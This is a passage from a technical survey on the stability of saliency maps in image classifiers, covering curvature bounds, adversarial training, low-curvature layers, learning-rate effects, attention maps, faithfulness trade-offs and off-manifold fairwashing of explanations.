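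However, a tolerance also makes unrelated maps look more similar. If 1,000 top pixels were scattered at random over a 224 × 224 image, about 63% of all positions would have one within three pixels, so two unrelated maps of this kind would score about 63%, compared with 2% without the tolerance. With 100 random pixels on an MNIST image and a tolerance of one pixel, they would score about 71%. Real top pixels form clusters, which lowers the chance level, but 79% on ImageNet is still weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Kamath and colleagues also tried to design an attack against their own measure, but it was weaker than the original attack, so the high scores may partly reflect the lack of a good attack.

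They also asked people to compare maps of flower images before and after a perturbation, and reported that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with the ordinary top-k overlap. This is weak evidence, because they counted an answer for LENS if the person found the two maps dissimilar but still related to the image, and for top-k overlap only if the person preferred the original map.

Averaging each map over small square windows makes comparisons tolerant of small shifts. Kamath and colleagues prove that this blurring never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps, so blurred maps also move by at most Kε. Tolerating shifts between neighbours makes no sense for tabular data, because features such as income and age have no positions, and swapping one for the other changes the stated reason for a decision. The gap and its safe radius are more useful for such data.

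*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticizes the choice of inputs as well as the measure. Tests based on adversarial attacks partly measure how robust the network's predictions are, so the paper instead compares maps for inputs that the network treats as similar. This separates the attribution method's robustness from the network's more cleanly, but does not show how far an attacker could change the map with a perturbation of a given size.

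## Lowering curvature without a Hessian penalty

The penalties described so far make training several times slower. Other choices can also lower curvature as a side effect, such as the network's training images, the design of its layers and the size of its weight updates.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training input with a nearby one that raises the loss as much as possible. It doesn't compare saliency maps at all, but Yeh and colleagues argue that it should still make them steadier. They consider a classifier with two classes, a single logit f and the logistic loss. Integrating the gradient along the line from x to x + δ, and then expanding the gradient inside the integral in the same way, gives

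f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵗ δᵀH(x + sδ)δ ds dt

The middle term is at most ε‖∇f(x)‖ and the double integral, which covers a triangle of area ½, is at most ½Kε². This is the inequality of Huang and colleagues again. The logistic loss never changes faster than the logit, and therefore

adversarial loss ≤ ordinary loss + ε‖∇f(x)‖ + ½Kε².

Yeh and colleagues conclude that adversarial training in effect penalises the norms of both the gradient and the Hessian. When the perturbation size ε is small, the gradient term makes up most of that penalty. In the quadratic example with ε = 0.1, it is 0.224 and the Hessian term is 0.020.

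However, the inequality shows only that a small gradient and Hessian make the adversarial loss small, not the converse. For example, suppose the logit is f(x) = 10 + sin(100x) and positive logits are correct. The logit never drops below 9, so the loss never exceeds 0.00013 and flattening the function would barely reduce it. But the function's slope reaches 100 and its second derivative reaches 10,000.

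Measurements link adversarial training to lower curvature and more stable saliency maps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the Hessian's eigenvalues shrank after adversarial fine-tuning. On MNIST, Yeh and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the maximum sensitivity of the gradient map from 2.32 to 0.21, and that of Integrated Gradients from 2.05 to 0.16. They measured the largest change among 50 random perturbations per image rather than attacking the explanation. The size of the drop is hard to interpret. The paper describes scaling every map to length 1 first, but two such maps can be at most 2 apart, so the 2.32 must be on another scale, and part of the drop may just reflect shorter gradients. Under the ranking attack of Chen and colleagues, adversarial training helped on only three of eight datasets.

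### Putting the explanation into the inner search

Robust Attribution Regularisation, the 2019 framework that includes IG-NORM, searches for the input change that most affects the attribution instead of the one that most raises the loss. It applies Integrated Gradients to the training loss ℓ, with the training input x as the baseline and a nearby input x′ as the endpoint. By completeness, the entries add up to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), which is the quantity that adversarial training maximises. IG-NORM adds up their absolute values instead, so that positive and negative entries cannot cancel:

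total loss = ℓ(x) + λ · max Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x → x′)| over all x′ within the budget

The inner search moves x′ in small steps that increase the sum and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The weight update then reduces the sum at the resulting x′. Each step differentiates an average of gradients at several points on the line from x to x′, which requires second derivatives at each of those points. IG-NORM therefore took nearly twice as long per epoch as adversarial training in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

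If each feature may change by up to a small ε, the searches in adversarial training and IG-NORM both reach a value of about ε · Σᵢ|∂ℓ/∂xᵢ| by shifting every feature in the direction that increases the loss. They differ in how they treat curvature. Suppose the gradient at x is zero and the Hessian of the loss has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adversarial training finds a loss increase of ½ε², all from the first feature. IG-NORM's sum of absolute values reaches ε² because it also includes the second feature, even though changing that feature lowers the loss. IG-NORM therefore also penalizes downward curvature, which adversarial training does not.

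The penalty still depends mostly on the size of the gradient, so a network can reduce the penalty by responding weakly to its input. This may be why the IG-NORM network in those tests fitted its training images so badly.

### Splitting curvature between layers

Another approach is to build the network from layers that can only bend a little. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, a later version of the paper whose width factors came up earlier, use the training loss as the score f and measure its normalised curvature:

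C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖

(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Multiplying the score by a constant does not change C. If C stays below some value C* throughout the ball, the logarithm of the map's length changes at a rate of at most C*, so the map can grow by a factor of at most exp(C*ε). The Hessian is then at most C* · exp(C*ε) · ‖∇f(x)‖ anywhere in the ball, which gives the paper's bound on the relative change:

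‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ C*ε · exp(C*ε)

C* also limits how much the map's direction can change. When the map is rescaled to length 1, it changes at a rate of at most C*, so it turns by at most C*ε radians.

To see how the layers contribute, take a network with one feature and two layers, f(x) = h(g(x)). Differentiating twice and dividing by the first derivative gives

f″/f′ = g″/g′ + (h″/h′) · g′

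where the derivatives of h are at g(x). The outer layer's curvature counts in proportion to the slope of the inner layer. With more layers, the slopes of all the earlier layers multiply the curvature of each one. (The printed formula also includes the layer's own slope. This is a slip, because the inequality would then fail for a single layer with a slope below 1.) A low total requires activations with little curvature and layers with small slopes.

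For softplus, the ratio of the second derivative to the first never exceeds β, so a small β keeps it low. But softplus outputs 0.69/β when its input is 0, and n of them in a row output ln(n + 1)/β. With β = 0.1 and 18 layers, that is already 29. Srinivas and colleagues therefore subtract a constant:

centred softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln((1 + exp(βz))/2)

This function is 0 at z = 0 no matter how many times it is stacked, and has the same derivatives as softplus. As β goes to zero, it approaches the line z/2. Each layer learns its own β.

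To control the slopes, they divide the weights of each convolutional or fully connected layer by their spectral norm, which fixes the layer's largest slope at 1. The network then cannot offset a low β in these layers by enlarging the weights. Batch normalisation is harder to control. These layers divide each channel by its standard deviation over the training data, so their largest slope is 1 divided by the smallest of these standard deviations. With this slope fixed at 1, networks diverged or failed to train. Srinivas and colleagues cap it at a learned value γ instead, and add a penalty on both kinds of parameter:

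penalty = λ_β · Σ βᵢ + λ_γ · Σ ln γⱼ

The penalty needs no extra backward pass and acts on the whole function instead of at the training inputs. It does not give a guaranteed bound, because that would require multiplying the γ values, and their product grows too fast to be useful in training.

The table shows results for an 18-layer network on test images from CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The ordinary network uses softplus with β = 1,000 to approximate ReLU. The finite-step penalty comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

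| Training | Accuracy | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 77.4% | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 100 |
| Low-curvature layers | 77.3% | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.2% | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 270 |
| Low-curvature layers and gradient penalty | 77.3% | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 350 |
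| Finite-step penalty | 76.5% | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 77.0% | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 500 |

The new layers cut the normalised curvature to about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. But ordinary softplus with weight decay, Dombrowski and colleagues' recipe, did equally well and took no extra time. In a separate test of the components, centred softplus alone gave a normalised curvature of 57 and capped batch normalisation alone gave 66, so either is enough. Spectral normalisation of the convolutions, the slowest component, left the curvature at 359. Srinivas and colleagues suspect that the batch normalisation layers offset the restriction.

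The best result came from combining low-curvature layers with a penalty on the gradient norm. The penalty shrinks the part of the loss Hessian that depends on the logits' gradients, and the layers shrink the part that depends on the logits' second derivatives.

Srinivas and colleagues also added random noise with a length between 0.001 and 0.1. The relative change in the map was about ten times smaller for the combined method than for ordinary training, which is roughly what we would expect from the bound. If C were 25 throughout a ball of radius 0.01, the map could turn by at most 14 degrees. With C = 271 the limit would be 155 degrees, which rules out very little. But the values in the table are averages over test images, so they do not guarantee either limit.

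For most of the networks, the gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, but the normalised curvature was nearly the same. The paper does not establish the cause. Confidence is a likely explanation, because networks tend to be more confident on their training images. Higher confidence shrinks the gradient and the Hessian of the loss together, so the effect cancels in their ratio. This matters for anyone who uses a Hessian penalty, because a Hessian norm measured on training images can make a network look much smoother than it will be on new ones.

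### A larger learning rate

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that training with a large learning rate can produce stable saliency maps without adding anything to the loss or the architecture. They link the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights to its curvature as a function of the input.

A large learning rate η prevents training from settling in a sharp minimum. If the loss has curvature a in some weight, and the weight is at distance w from the minimum, one update takes it to (1 − ηa)w. When a is greater than 2/η, the update overshoots and leaves the weight further from the minimum than before. Wu and Su proved a stronger condition for stochastic gradient descent in 2023. At a stable minimum of a squared-error loss, the part of the curvature that comes from first derivatives adds up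 to at most 2/η over all directions.

Flatness in the weights carries over to the input because the first layer computes Wx, so a suitable change in W can have the same effect as any small change in x. For a logit z, this gives

‖∇ₓz‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇_W z‖

where the subscripts mark what one differentiates with respect to. Similar inequalities hold for the later layers. Together with the limit of 2/η they give

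largest eigenvalue of the input curvature ≤ 2/(η · c(x))

where c(x) is a sum over layers. Each term is the squared size of the layer's input, divided by the squared norm of its weights and by the squared sensitivity of that input to x. For the first layer it is ‖x‖²/‖W‖².

The result assumes that training is close to a stable minimum, that the loss has second derivatives in the weights and the inputs, and that c(x) does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked the last assumption on a three-layer MNIST network, where c(x) rose with the learning rate. They derive the result for a squared-error loss and expect cross-entropy to behave similarly.

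Even with these assumptions, the argument shows only that a larger learning rate lowers an upper bound on the input curvature, not the curvature itself. According to the proof, the eigenvalue equals (2/η − r)/c, where r is the slack in the bound, and r shrinks as η grows. But a smaller r raises the eigenvalue. With c = 1, if 2/η falls from 10 to 5 and r falls from 9 to 1, the eigenvalue rises from 1 to 4. The curvature in this argument also depends only on the logits' gradients and not on how fast those gradients change, so for a ReLU network it leaves out the edges between linear regions. The case for a large learning rate therefore depends on the experiments.

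The main experiment used a 50-layer convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both were trained on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The score is the log-probability of the predicted class. Sensitivity is the largest distance a ten-step explanation attack finds between the original and attacked maps. Both maps are scaled to length 1, so sensitivity ranges from 0 to 2. The table gives its mean and standard deviation over 500 images for ResNet-50, and only the mean for the transformer.

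| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 77% | 0.61 ± 0.54 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 ± 0.24 | 73% | 0.07 |
| "Explicit curvature" penalty | 84% | 0.11 ± 0.31 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Flat-minimum search in the weights (SAM) | 79% | 0.30 ± 0.54 | 66% | 0.10 |
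| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 ± 0.21 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 59% | 0.06 |

For ResNet-50, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The large learning rate achieved this with no extra computation per update, while the explicit penalty made training about four times slower. However, the standard deviations are large, and the one for the large learning rate is more than twice the mean. Since sensitivity cannot be negative, a minority of images must have maps that still change a lot.

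The "explicit curvature" baseline penalises the squared length of the gradient, not the Hessian, so the experiment does not compare a large learning rate with a Hessian penalty. The other baselines were not at their strongest. They all used a learning rate of 0.005 for ResNet-50, against 0.5 for the large-rate network, because several diverge at higher rates. The adversary in adversarial training had a budget of only 0.0001.

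The accuracies are also low for this dataset, on which Bhusal and colleagues reached 96.3% with an ordinary 18-layer network. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training when the loss reached a set threshold, so that they could compare networks that fit the training data about equally well. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the learning rate, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in fully trained networks.

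With the swapped activation, the network's accuracy is 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, so sensitivity alone is a poor criterion. The β-smoothing of Dombrowski and colleagues preserves the original network's accuracy because it uses the smooth copy only to compute the map. However, a copy that cannot classify the images is hardly a good description of the original network.

On smaller datasets the results are mixed. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of the gradient map from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training lowered it to 0.18 and using softplus from the start lowered it to 0.08. The gradient penalty raised it to 0.57. For Integrated Gradients, the large learning rate slightly increased sensitivity, from 0.11 to 0.14. For a small transformer on STL-10, which has few labelled images, it made almost no difference to the sensitivity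 of the gradient map (0.69 and 0.65).

Transformers also need a smaller learning rate for the final layer, because a single large rate makes their training unstable. The curvature of the loss in the final layer's weights grows with the squared length of that layer's input, which tends to be large in these networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore used a rate of 0.01 for the final layer of the ImageNette transformer and 0.1 for the rest.

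### Why attention maps behave differently

Each layer of a transformer computes how much each patch draws on every other patch. A softmax turns the raw attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. People often display these weights as a map of what the network uses. An attention map is not a gradient of the network's output score, so K does not limit how far it can change.

How far an attacker can change the map depends on how concentrated the weights are, which one can measure by their entropy. Entropy is highest when all patches have equal weight. If the weights had to stay equal at every input, an attacker could not change the map at all. The lower the entropy can go, the more weight can move from one patch to another.

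A large learning rate tends to enlarge the matrices that produce the raw scores, which lowers the entropy. With two patches, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + exp(−sd)), where d is the difference between their scores and s is the scale of the matrices. If an attacker raises d from 0 to 0.1, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.52 when s = 1, but to 0.73 when s = 10.

Mehrpanah and colleagues state as a proposition that sensitivity decreases as the minimum possible entropy rises. Their proof shows only that an upper limit on sensitivity, the greatest distance between any two permitted attention maps, cannot increase.

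On Imagenette, the large learning rate left the sensitivity of the last layer's attention map at 0.14 but made three other kinds of attention map much less stable. For attention rollout, which combines the maps of successive layers, sensitivity rose from 0.12 to 0.35. The average entropy fell from 5.26 to 5.03 (the maximum is 5.27). The gradient penalty had a similar effect.

The entropy explanation does not fit every result. On CIFAR-10, the large learning rate reduced the sensitivity of the last layer's attention map from 0.91 to 0.00, although the average entropy was almost exactly at its maximum in both networks.

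To test whether the softmax was responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced it with a function whose attention weights need not add up to 1. The large learning rate then lowered the sensitivity of the last layer's map from 0.47 to 0.33 and that of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17. The replacement worked with only one of the activation functions they tried, GELU, and it made a fifth kind of map, which multiplies attention by gradients, less stable. On four of the five kinds of map, the modified transformer with the large learning rate was more sensitive than the standard transformer with the small one, so the replacement is not a way to get steadier attention maps. The researchers present it as a check on the theory, not a solution.

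### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues, whose single-layer bounds appeared earlier, combine adversarial training with a small block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. If A is the output of the first convolutional or residual block, the next layer receives

A + Conv(G(A))

where G applies a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter to each channel and Conv is a learned mixture of the channels. The idea is that blurring removes fine fluctuations in the features, which would otherwise make the gradient vary quickly with the input. Since A also passes through unblurred, the design does not force the fluctuations out. The paper doesn't measure the Hessian, so the reduction in curvature remains a motivation and not a finding.

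The blurring is meant to repair a side effect of adversarial training. To measure it, Bhusal and colleagues use relative output stability. For maps φ and logits z, it is

max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′))/φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

over nearby inputs x′ with the same prediction, where the division by φ(x) is entry by entry and a small constant keeps the denominator above zero. Lower is better. A high value means that the map changes a lot although the logits hardly do.

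The table shows results for gradient maps of 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels are equally important and close to 1 if a few pixels dominate.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
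| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
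| Imagenette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the saliency maps sparser, and in a separate test they changed less under random noise. But it worsened relative output stability on all three datasets. Smoothing reversed about two thirds of that decline on Fashion-MNIST, most of it on Imagenette, and almost none of it on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training still had the best stability on all three.

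The measure itself may account for part of the deterioration. Adversarial training makes the logits respond less to small input changes, which shrinks the denominator. If the change in the map falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while the change in the logits falls from 0.1 to 0.04, the ratio rises from 4 to 5, even though the map changes half as much. Sparser maps also contain more entries near zero, and dividing by those inflates the numerator.

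The benefit of Gaussian smoothing is also uncertain because it may be smaller than the variation between training runs. According to the formula in the appendix, the filter's standard deviation for a 28 × 28 image is about 4.6 pixels. Across a 3 × 3 window, its corner weights are then 95% of the central one, so it is almost a mean filter. Yet on Fashion-MNIST, Bhusal and colleagues report a relative output stability for the gradient of 12.16 with a mean filter and 11.77 with the Gaussian filter. For Integrated Gradients, the values are 10.18 and 8.56. Filters this similar should give closer results, so much of the difference is probably variation between training runs. For Integrated Gradients, the gap between the two filters is 1.62, while the reported improvement from Gaussian smoothing is 0.63, from 9.19 to 8.56.

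The experiments also don't include a network with smoothing but without adversarial training. Such a network would show whether saliency maps can be made steadier without losing 10 percentage points of accuracy, or more than 25 on Imagenette.

Bhusal and colleagues then asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without telling them which network each map came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, so nearly all of the gain in trust came from adversarial training. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed one the most comprehensible, 27%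 the adversarial one and 15% the ordinary one. The two networks that the students trusted more make about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images as the ordinary network.

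## When a more stable map is a worse explanation

A linear model has K = 0, so its saliency map is the same at every input, however badly the model performs. Suppose the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to another. The score x₁x₂ separates the classes, and its map (x₂, x₁) changes from input to input because the effect of each feature depends on the other. A linear score has a more stable map but classifies at most three of the four inputs correctly.

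If K is low, the model is nearly linear near x, so its gradient map describes it well there, whether or not the model has learned its task. The map gives the change in score as ∇f(x)·δ, and within the budget this estimate is wrong by at most ½Kε². Similarly, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) states that a gradient map is completely faithful only to a model without curvature. According to the paper, naively minimising sensitivity also leads to a constant, trivial explanation. A map that assigns 1 to every feature of every input, for example, is perfectly stable for any network.

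### Should the map change when the output does?

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues objected to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's proposal to limit an explanation's Lipschitz constant. They argued that the explanation would then hardly change even when a small change in the input drastically altered the network's confidence.

*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim) presents RelEx, which leaves the network unchanged and learns a mask, with values from 0 to 1, so that noisy copies of the image keep their class when multiplied by it. In one example, an adversarial change lowered an ordinary network's probability for the original class from 0.986 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the probability was still 0.999 when the altered image was multiplied by the mask. The mask shows that the altered image still contains evidence for the original class, but doesn't explain why the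 network changed its prediction.

The objection is weaker for the gradient itself. If the score is 20x₁ + x₂, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the score by 2 while the map stays at (20, 1), and the map at the original input accounts for the whole change. In general, the original map leaves at most ½Kε² of any change in the score unexplained, which is small when K is small. The problem arises when a method keeps the map steady even though the gradient changes.

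A limit on K restricts what the model can learn. Suppose a patient's risk falls by 1 per degree up to 37 °C and rises by 1 per degree above it. The model's slope needs at least 2/K degrees to change from −1 to 1. With K = 0.5, that is 4 degrees, so the model would have to spread the turn across most of the temperature range that matters to a doctor.

Later penalties do not follow the 2019 remedy of bounding curvature only along the surface of constant output. The 2020 Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues and SSR, the eigenvalue penalty of Wang and colleagues, both also include the direction of the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues describe their own penalty as roughly a penalty on all the principal curvatures and SSR as a penalty on the largest one, but principal curvatures involve only directions along the surface. For confident predictions, the leading eigenvector of SSR's Hessian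 is often nearly parallel to the gradient, so SSR mostly penalises the direction that the remedy leaves unconstrained.

A penalty that followed the remedy would need little extra computation. It would remove the component of the random vector v along the gradient, multiply by H, and then remove the component of the result along the gradient. In the two-feature quadratic example, this reduces the squared norm from 20 to 4.84.

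### Faithful to which model?

A map can be faithful to the network that makes the predictions, or to the network that existed before someone smoothed or retrained it.

| Method | Network that makes the predictions | What the map describes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Original | The original network at x |
| SmoothGrad | Original | The original network, averaged over noise around x |
| β-smoothing | Original | A copy with the same weights but softplus activations |
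| Hessian penalty, adversarial training, softplus from the start, large learning rate | New | The new network at x |

If a bank rejected an applicant using its old network, a more stable map from a retrained network does not explain that rejection, even if the retrained network would have produced the same decision.

Whether smoothing makes a map less faithful depends on how faithfulness is defined. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) defines it as closeness to the gradient, so the plain gradient is perfect and any smoothed map that differs from it is worse. Faithfulness can also be defined as how well the map predicts changes in the score, in which case whether smoothing reduces it depends on the size of the change. For example, the score x + 0.01·sin(100x) has a gradient of 2 at x = 0, while SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives almost exactly 1.

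| Increase in x | Actual rise in the score | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The gradient accurately describes how the model's output responds to tiny changes in the image, while SmoothGrad does so for larger changes. SmoothGrad is probably more useful to someone who wants to know what would happen if a visible part of the image changed.

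Yeh and colleagues offer a related defence of stable maps in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). They define infidelity as the average squared error in using the map to predict how the score responds to chosen perturbations. Robust infidelity is the worst infidelity at any input near x. If the map changes much more between two neighbouring inputs than the network's response to the perturbations does, the map must be wrong for at least one of them. They prove a lower bound on robust infidelity that grows with the difference between the map's sensitivity and that of the network's response. Making such a map less sensitive can therefore also make it more accurate.

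### Measured trade-offs

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations. A model that is already robust therefore has stable maps with no loss of faithfulness. For other models, averaging over nearby inputs makes the explanations more robust but can make them less faithful. They proved this trade-off for SmoothGrad and confirmed it in experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures. However, *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* points out that Tan and Tian's faithfulness metric is equivalent to closeness to the gradient if the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. In that setting, some loss of faithfulness follows almost by definition, because smoothing moves the map away from the gradient.

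Tests that remove pixels can give the opposite result, as when the β-smoothed maps beat the plain gradient at pixel flipping. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) evaluates MeTFA, a method that computes a map for many noisy inputs and applies a statistical test to each feature. MeTFA slightly lowered some explanation methods' faithfulness on the usual tests, but greatly raised it on versions of those tests designed to be robust to noise. The paper suggests that unsmoothed maps may overfit to fragile features and artefacts. This is plausible, but a faithful map should still include any fragile feature that the network uses.

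Mehrpanah and colleagues distrust pixel removal because the results depend on the replacement value and the order of removal, and because the altered images are unlike the training data. Their own measure, the change in graininess, varies widely between networks. SmoothGrad changed graininess by 27% on their small ReLU networks, 6% on a pretrained ResNet-50 and less than 1% on a vision transformer. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the activations of a late layer, changed it by about 50% on the ResNet-50 and 18% on the transformer.

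Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD, a test that removes pixels and fills them in from their neighbours to make the altered images less artificial. Higher scores mean that accuracy falls faster when the most important pixels are removed first.

| Dataset | Map | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
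| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Imagenette | Gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Imagenette | Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Faithfulness did not generally fall in these results. Adversarial training raised three of the six scores and lowered two by 0.01 each. Adding the smoothing block raised the gradient's scores on all three datasets but lowered those of Integrated Gradients on two. However, each score measures how faithful a map is to the network that produced it, so the table cannot show whether the steadier maps describe the ordinary network. Comparing the columns is also risky, because a network that performs badly when pixels are missing will score higher with almost any map.

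Lim and colleagues also derive a trade-off between a mask's robustness and its accuracy, arguing that a mask with a smaller total is more robust but less accurate. The inequality they cite for accuracy gives an upper limit on the classification loss, and this limit grows with the total. A higher limit on the loss does not imply higher accuracy, so the inequality does not show that a smaller total makes a mask less accurate. The extreme case does support that claim, since an all-zero mask is perfectly robust but useless.

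### Stability between training runs

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study whether networks trained on different samples of the same data have similar maps for the same input. They state that this kind of stability does not imply robustness to adversarial perturbations. Because the input does not change, their results are not evidence for or against a bound based on K.

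When two ResNet-50 networks were each trained on a separate set of 500,000 ImageNet images, their plain-gradient maps shared roughly 57 of the 500 most salient pixels. With SmoothGrad, at a σ of 15% of the pixel range, the maps shared about 109. Smoothing increased this overlap in all 16 comparisons, which also covered other attribution methods, training recipes and architectures. Most of the top pixels still differed, so even a smoothed map depends heavily on which network was trained.

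Smoothing also moves the map away from the plain gradient, and this distance grew with σ in their experiments. Their theoretical limit on the distance is proportional to σ√d. A limit of this form follows from K. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, and the gradient changes by at most K times the length of the noise, so SmoothGrad differs from the gradient by at most Kσ√d (if K holds everywhere). Smoothing can therefore move the map less when K is small, but it may also add less stability. For a quadratic score, the effects of the noise cancel exactly, so SmoothGrad equals the gradient and is no more stable under input changes.

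Ye and Farnia conclude that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a misclassification wants to see the quirks of a particular network, while someone using a network to find which part of the retina shows signs of anaemia wants a result that would still hold if the network were retrained.

### Directions that the data leave open

The lender who replaced 2x₁ with 2x₂ exploited two columns that were always equal. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show that the same trick works far more generally. They assume that real data lie on a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features. The data determine how the score changes along this surface, but not how it changes in directions perpendicular to the surface. They prove that for any classifier there is another with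 the same outputs everywhere on the surface, whose gradient has any chosen values in the perpendicular directions. Since almost all directions are perpendicular, the new map can resemble almost any target.

Their example is a bank whose logit is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which is always 40% of income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the logit without changing any decision. This changes the saliency map from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender's share of total importance falls from 90% to 0.06%.

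As in the lender's case, K is zero before and after the manipulation. Even in a nonlinear model, adding a linear expression leaves the Hessian unchanged at every input, so K and every Hessian penalty on the score keep the same values.

The score's Lipschitz constant L does rise, from 0.9 to 1,077. An auditor who capped L would catch this version, but a multiplier of 10 instead of 1,000 is enough to reduce gender's share to 6%, and it raises L to only 10.8.

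Anders and colleagues also retrained image networks so that their saliency maps showed the number 42. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the retraining changed accuracy by only about 0.2%, and a single retrained network showed the 42 in its gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients maps.

Their defence keeps only the part of the map that lies along the data surface. In the bank example, this gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both models, and gender again ranks highest. For images, they had to estimate the surface. On the two simpler datasets, they fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10, they needed an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, which took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. They expect ImageNet to be difficult and to require a lot of computation. Attacks aimed directly at these projected maps were much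 less successful.

Projection also reduces faithfulness. The manipulated bank model does respond strongly to taxes when income is fixed, and the plain gradient correctly shows this. But this sensitivity is irrelevant to real applicants, because their taxes and income always move together.

### Judging maps by their alignment with the data

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, turn this projection into a criterion by dividing the length of the projected map by the length of the full map. The result is 1 if the map lies entirely along the data surface and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. They tested maps on digit images they had generated, so they knew the surface exactly. Its dimension k was 10 and the input dimension d was 1,024, so a random vector would score about √(k/d), or 0.10. The plain gradient scored 0.31, Gradient×Input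 0.40, and the gradient of an adversarially trained network 0.68. Even at 0.68, more than half of the map's squared length is perpendicular to the surface.

In a user study with CIFAR-10 images, participants chose Gradient×Input over the plain gradient 217 times to 36 when asked which better highlighted the object. The average scores were 0.43 and 0.27, and a random vector would score 0.22. Part of this advantage may have little to do with the network, because multiplying any map by the image makes it look more like the image.

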